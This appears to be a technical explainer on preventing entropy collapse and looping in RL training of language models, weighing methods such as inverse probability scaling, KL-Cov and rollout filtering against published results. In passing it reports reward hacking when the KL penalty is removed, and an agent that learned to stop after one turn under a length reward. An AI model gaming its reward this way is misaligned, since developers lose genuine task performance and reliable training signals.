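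A proportional target would have been much safer for the wedding-party model. If wedding stories score 0.91 and one other kind of story scores 0.90, weddings get 50.3% of the probability instead of all of it. But a proportional target also preserves mediocre outcomes. If one outcome scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.1 each, the best one gets only about 1%.

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, all of them known. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

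| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures seen from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of four, coverage was only 17.6%.

One of the results on designing molecules is harder to trust because the baseline method, REINVENT, looks unusually weak. It found about one good molecule within 5,000 evaluations, while the new method found 1,478. In an earlier comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward adapted from the same source and the same score threshold, and their REINVENT runs needed only 1,427 evaluations to find 100 good molecules. Different settings may explain the gap between the two REINVENT results.

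Inverse probability scaling also requires outcomes that a program can count. If eight stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper all have different wording, each is a separate outcome with a share of 1/8. Every reward is then multiplied by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. Someone would first have to group the stories by theme. Even on a grid with two countable goals, the policy kept reaching both goals but settled on a few paths to each.

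Weakening or removing the KL penalty is simpler than either method. *SAGE* (2026) notes that this can widen the range of solutions a model finds over many attempts, but often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

### Changing the update

Cui and colleagues leave the reward alone and restrict the few tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token in a batch, they calculate

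(ln p − average ln p) × (advantage − average advantage).

An update with a large positive product lowers entropy. In the first step of one run, the product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

Their first method, Clip-Cov, leaves about two in every 10,000 tokens out of the update, chosen at random from those with high products (between 1 and 5). The second, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products. The penalty applied to 20 tokens in 10,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model and two in 10,000 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

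Clip-Cov probably selects mostly rare tokens in failed attempts, rather than confident tokens in successful ones. If the average log-probability is −0.25 and the average advantage is zero, no token in a correct attempt can have a product above 0.66, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and the highest advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 has a product of 4.4. Clip-Cov would therefore mostly stop these rare tokens from becoming even rarer, which preserves alternatives, including some that led to mistakes.

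Cui and colleagues compared both methods with plain GRPO and with a variant called clip-higher. In their GRPO setup, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% since the rollouts. Clip-higher raises this limit to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain more. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
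| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov beat clip-higher by 1.8 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger one. Once plain GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. But Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and accuracy, so the higher entropy may not explain the gains.

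Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, adjust every token's update instead of a few. They estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then add up the increases, U, and the decreases, D. They calculate

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. If U is 2 and D is 6, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 3. In their experiments, λ averaged only 0.001, so the typical correction was a tenth of a percent. The increases and decreases must usually have been almost equal, although the paper describes the imbalance as severe.

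Their experiments also tested GRPO with one update per batch of rollouts and a higher learning rate. Standard GRPO makes eight updates per batch, so the later ones use data from a slightly outdated policy. With one update, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 50.1%, although entropy still collapsed. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which made eight updates per batch, reached 50.7% and 50.5%. Most of the improvement over standard GRPO was therefore possible without preserving entropy.

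Entropy flow optimisation also uses one update per batch and reached 52.4%, so balancing the updates added 2.3 points, and it added 1.8 on a second model. For every method, Xu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

### Why more entropy can be the wrong aim

Rewarding entropy, the most obvious way to prevent its collapse, worked poorly in experiments by Cui and colleagues. A bonus with a weight of 0.001 or less had little effect, while a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

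Xu and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy surged and responses became much longer. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model had a 50.1% chance of answering correctly at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 59.8% for GRPO without the bonus. The bonus increased randomness but reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

One reason is that the bonus rewards nonsense as well as useful alternatives. Suppose a token has a probability of 1. Moving 1% of this to one sensible alternative raises the entropy to 0.056. Spreading the same 1% evenly over 50,000 nonsense tokens raises it to 0.164, which makes the bonus almost three times as large. If 1% went to nonsense tokens at every position, a 500-token answer would contain at least one of them 99% of the time.

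Extra entropy also doesn't help a model escape a loop if it only varies the wording of ordinary sentences and leaves the token probabilities inside the loop unchanged. In the agent runs with cyclical entropy, repeated sentences were more common when entropy was high.

A more direct test would compare two models trained on the same data, one with plain GRPO and one with KL-Cov. Researchers could give both the same repeated sentences and calculate their escape probabilities, then count loops on ordinary tasks. Until somebody does this, higher entropy is only indirect evidence that a model will loop less.

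### Changing the data

Developers can also choose which rollouts to learn from. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues ranked the starting points in each batch by the standard deviation of their rewards and kept only the highest. With PPO on Frozen Lake, training stayed stable for 100 steps without the filter and for 140 steps when they kept the top 75%. When they kept the top half, training didn't collapse during the run. GRPO benefited less, perhaps because groups with identical rewards already contribute nothing to its reward signal.

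The filter in the final recipe kept only the top 25%. The recipe delayed collapse and raised success rates, but it also removed the KL penalty and used clip-higher, so these gains can't be attributed to the filter alone. Agents also learned faster and did better on new tasks when training used fresher data, with each batch serving for one update instead of five or ten.

Filtering discards rollouts that took a lot of compute to generate. *EchoRL* (2026) argues that some of them are still useful. In its example, four correct solutions to an algebra problem earn the same reward, although one uses a clever shortcut and the others use brute force. The method finds the step with the highest average entropy across the correct attempts and trains the model to imitate that attempt up to that step. It improved benchmark scores by up to 5.6 points. High entropy is an imperfect sign of a clever idea,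 because the model can be just as uncertain when it is confused.

Other filters remove bad behaviour, such as empty turns, in which an agent neither calls a tool nor gives an answer. A developer can leave out just those turns or reject every attempt that contains one. The long o3-mini stall in Vending-Bench consisted largely of empty turns. A filter like the one in *EvoTrainer* could also reject degenerate attempts, but it is unclear from that run's counts whether removing them would have prevented the decline.

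If a developer rejects attempts that fail by looping, the model no longer learns to avoid loops. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, two fail normally and four fail by looping. With all eight in the group, each loop has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes it less likely. If the developer removes the loops, the normal failures get an advantage of −1 and the loops get no penalty.

There is a stronger reason to reject a repetitive attempt when it still gets the right answer, because training would otherwise reinforce the repetition. Lowering its reward might also work, but the penalty needs testing, because a reward for short attempts in *EvoTrainer* produced an agent that stopped after one turn.

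### Self-conversations as a check during training

Another proposal is to have copies of the model talk to each other at regular intervals during training and track how many turns pass before the conversation degenerates. These conversations could reveal that the model keeps returning to one subject or repeating a farewell, which wouldn't show up in its accuracy on mathematics problems. A developer could use the result to stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint, though the test itself doesn't change the training.

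Nobody seems to have tested whether this gives useful warnings. The closest evidence comes from the self-conversations of Olmo's intermediate versions, which the researcher ran after training ended, and from Anthropic's comparison of finished Claude models. Neither experiment tested whether models whose conversations degenerated sooner also looped more often during tasks.

The check would take little compute. A hundred conversations of 30 messages, at 200 tokens per message, total 600,000 tokens. Cui and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses for each batch of training data, or about 4 million tokens if responses average 1,000 tokens each. A hundred conversations would give an estimate of the share that degenerate, with a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

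Interpreting the result would be harder. An alarm during Olmo's supervised fine-tuning would have been correct about that checkpoint but misleading about the final model, because preference training later removed most of the exact repetition. The near-silence late in reinforcement learning might deserve a warning, or it might only mean that the model had less to add in a conversation with a copy of itself.

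To test whether degeneration in self-conversations predicts looping on long tasks, researchers could measure how quickly a dozen checkpoints from one training run degenerate when talking to themselves, then run the same checkpoints as agents on long tasks. If the checkpoints whose conversations degenerate soonest also loop most often on the tasks, the self-conversation test would be worth running during training. It would have to detect more than the known kinds of degeneration, since newer Claude models got stuck in different ways from older ones.
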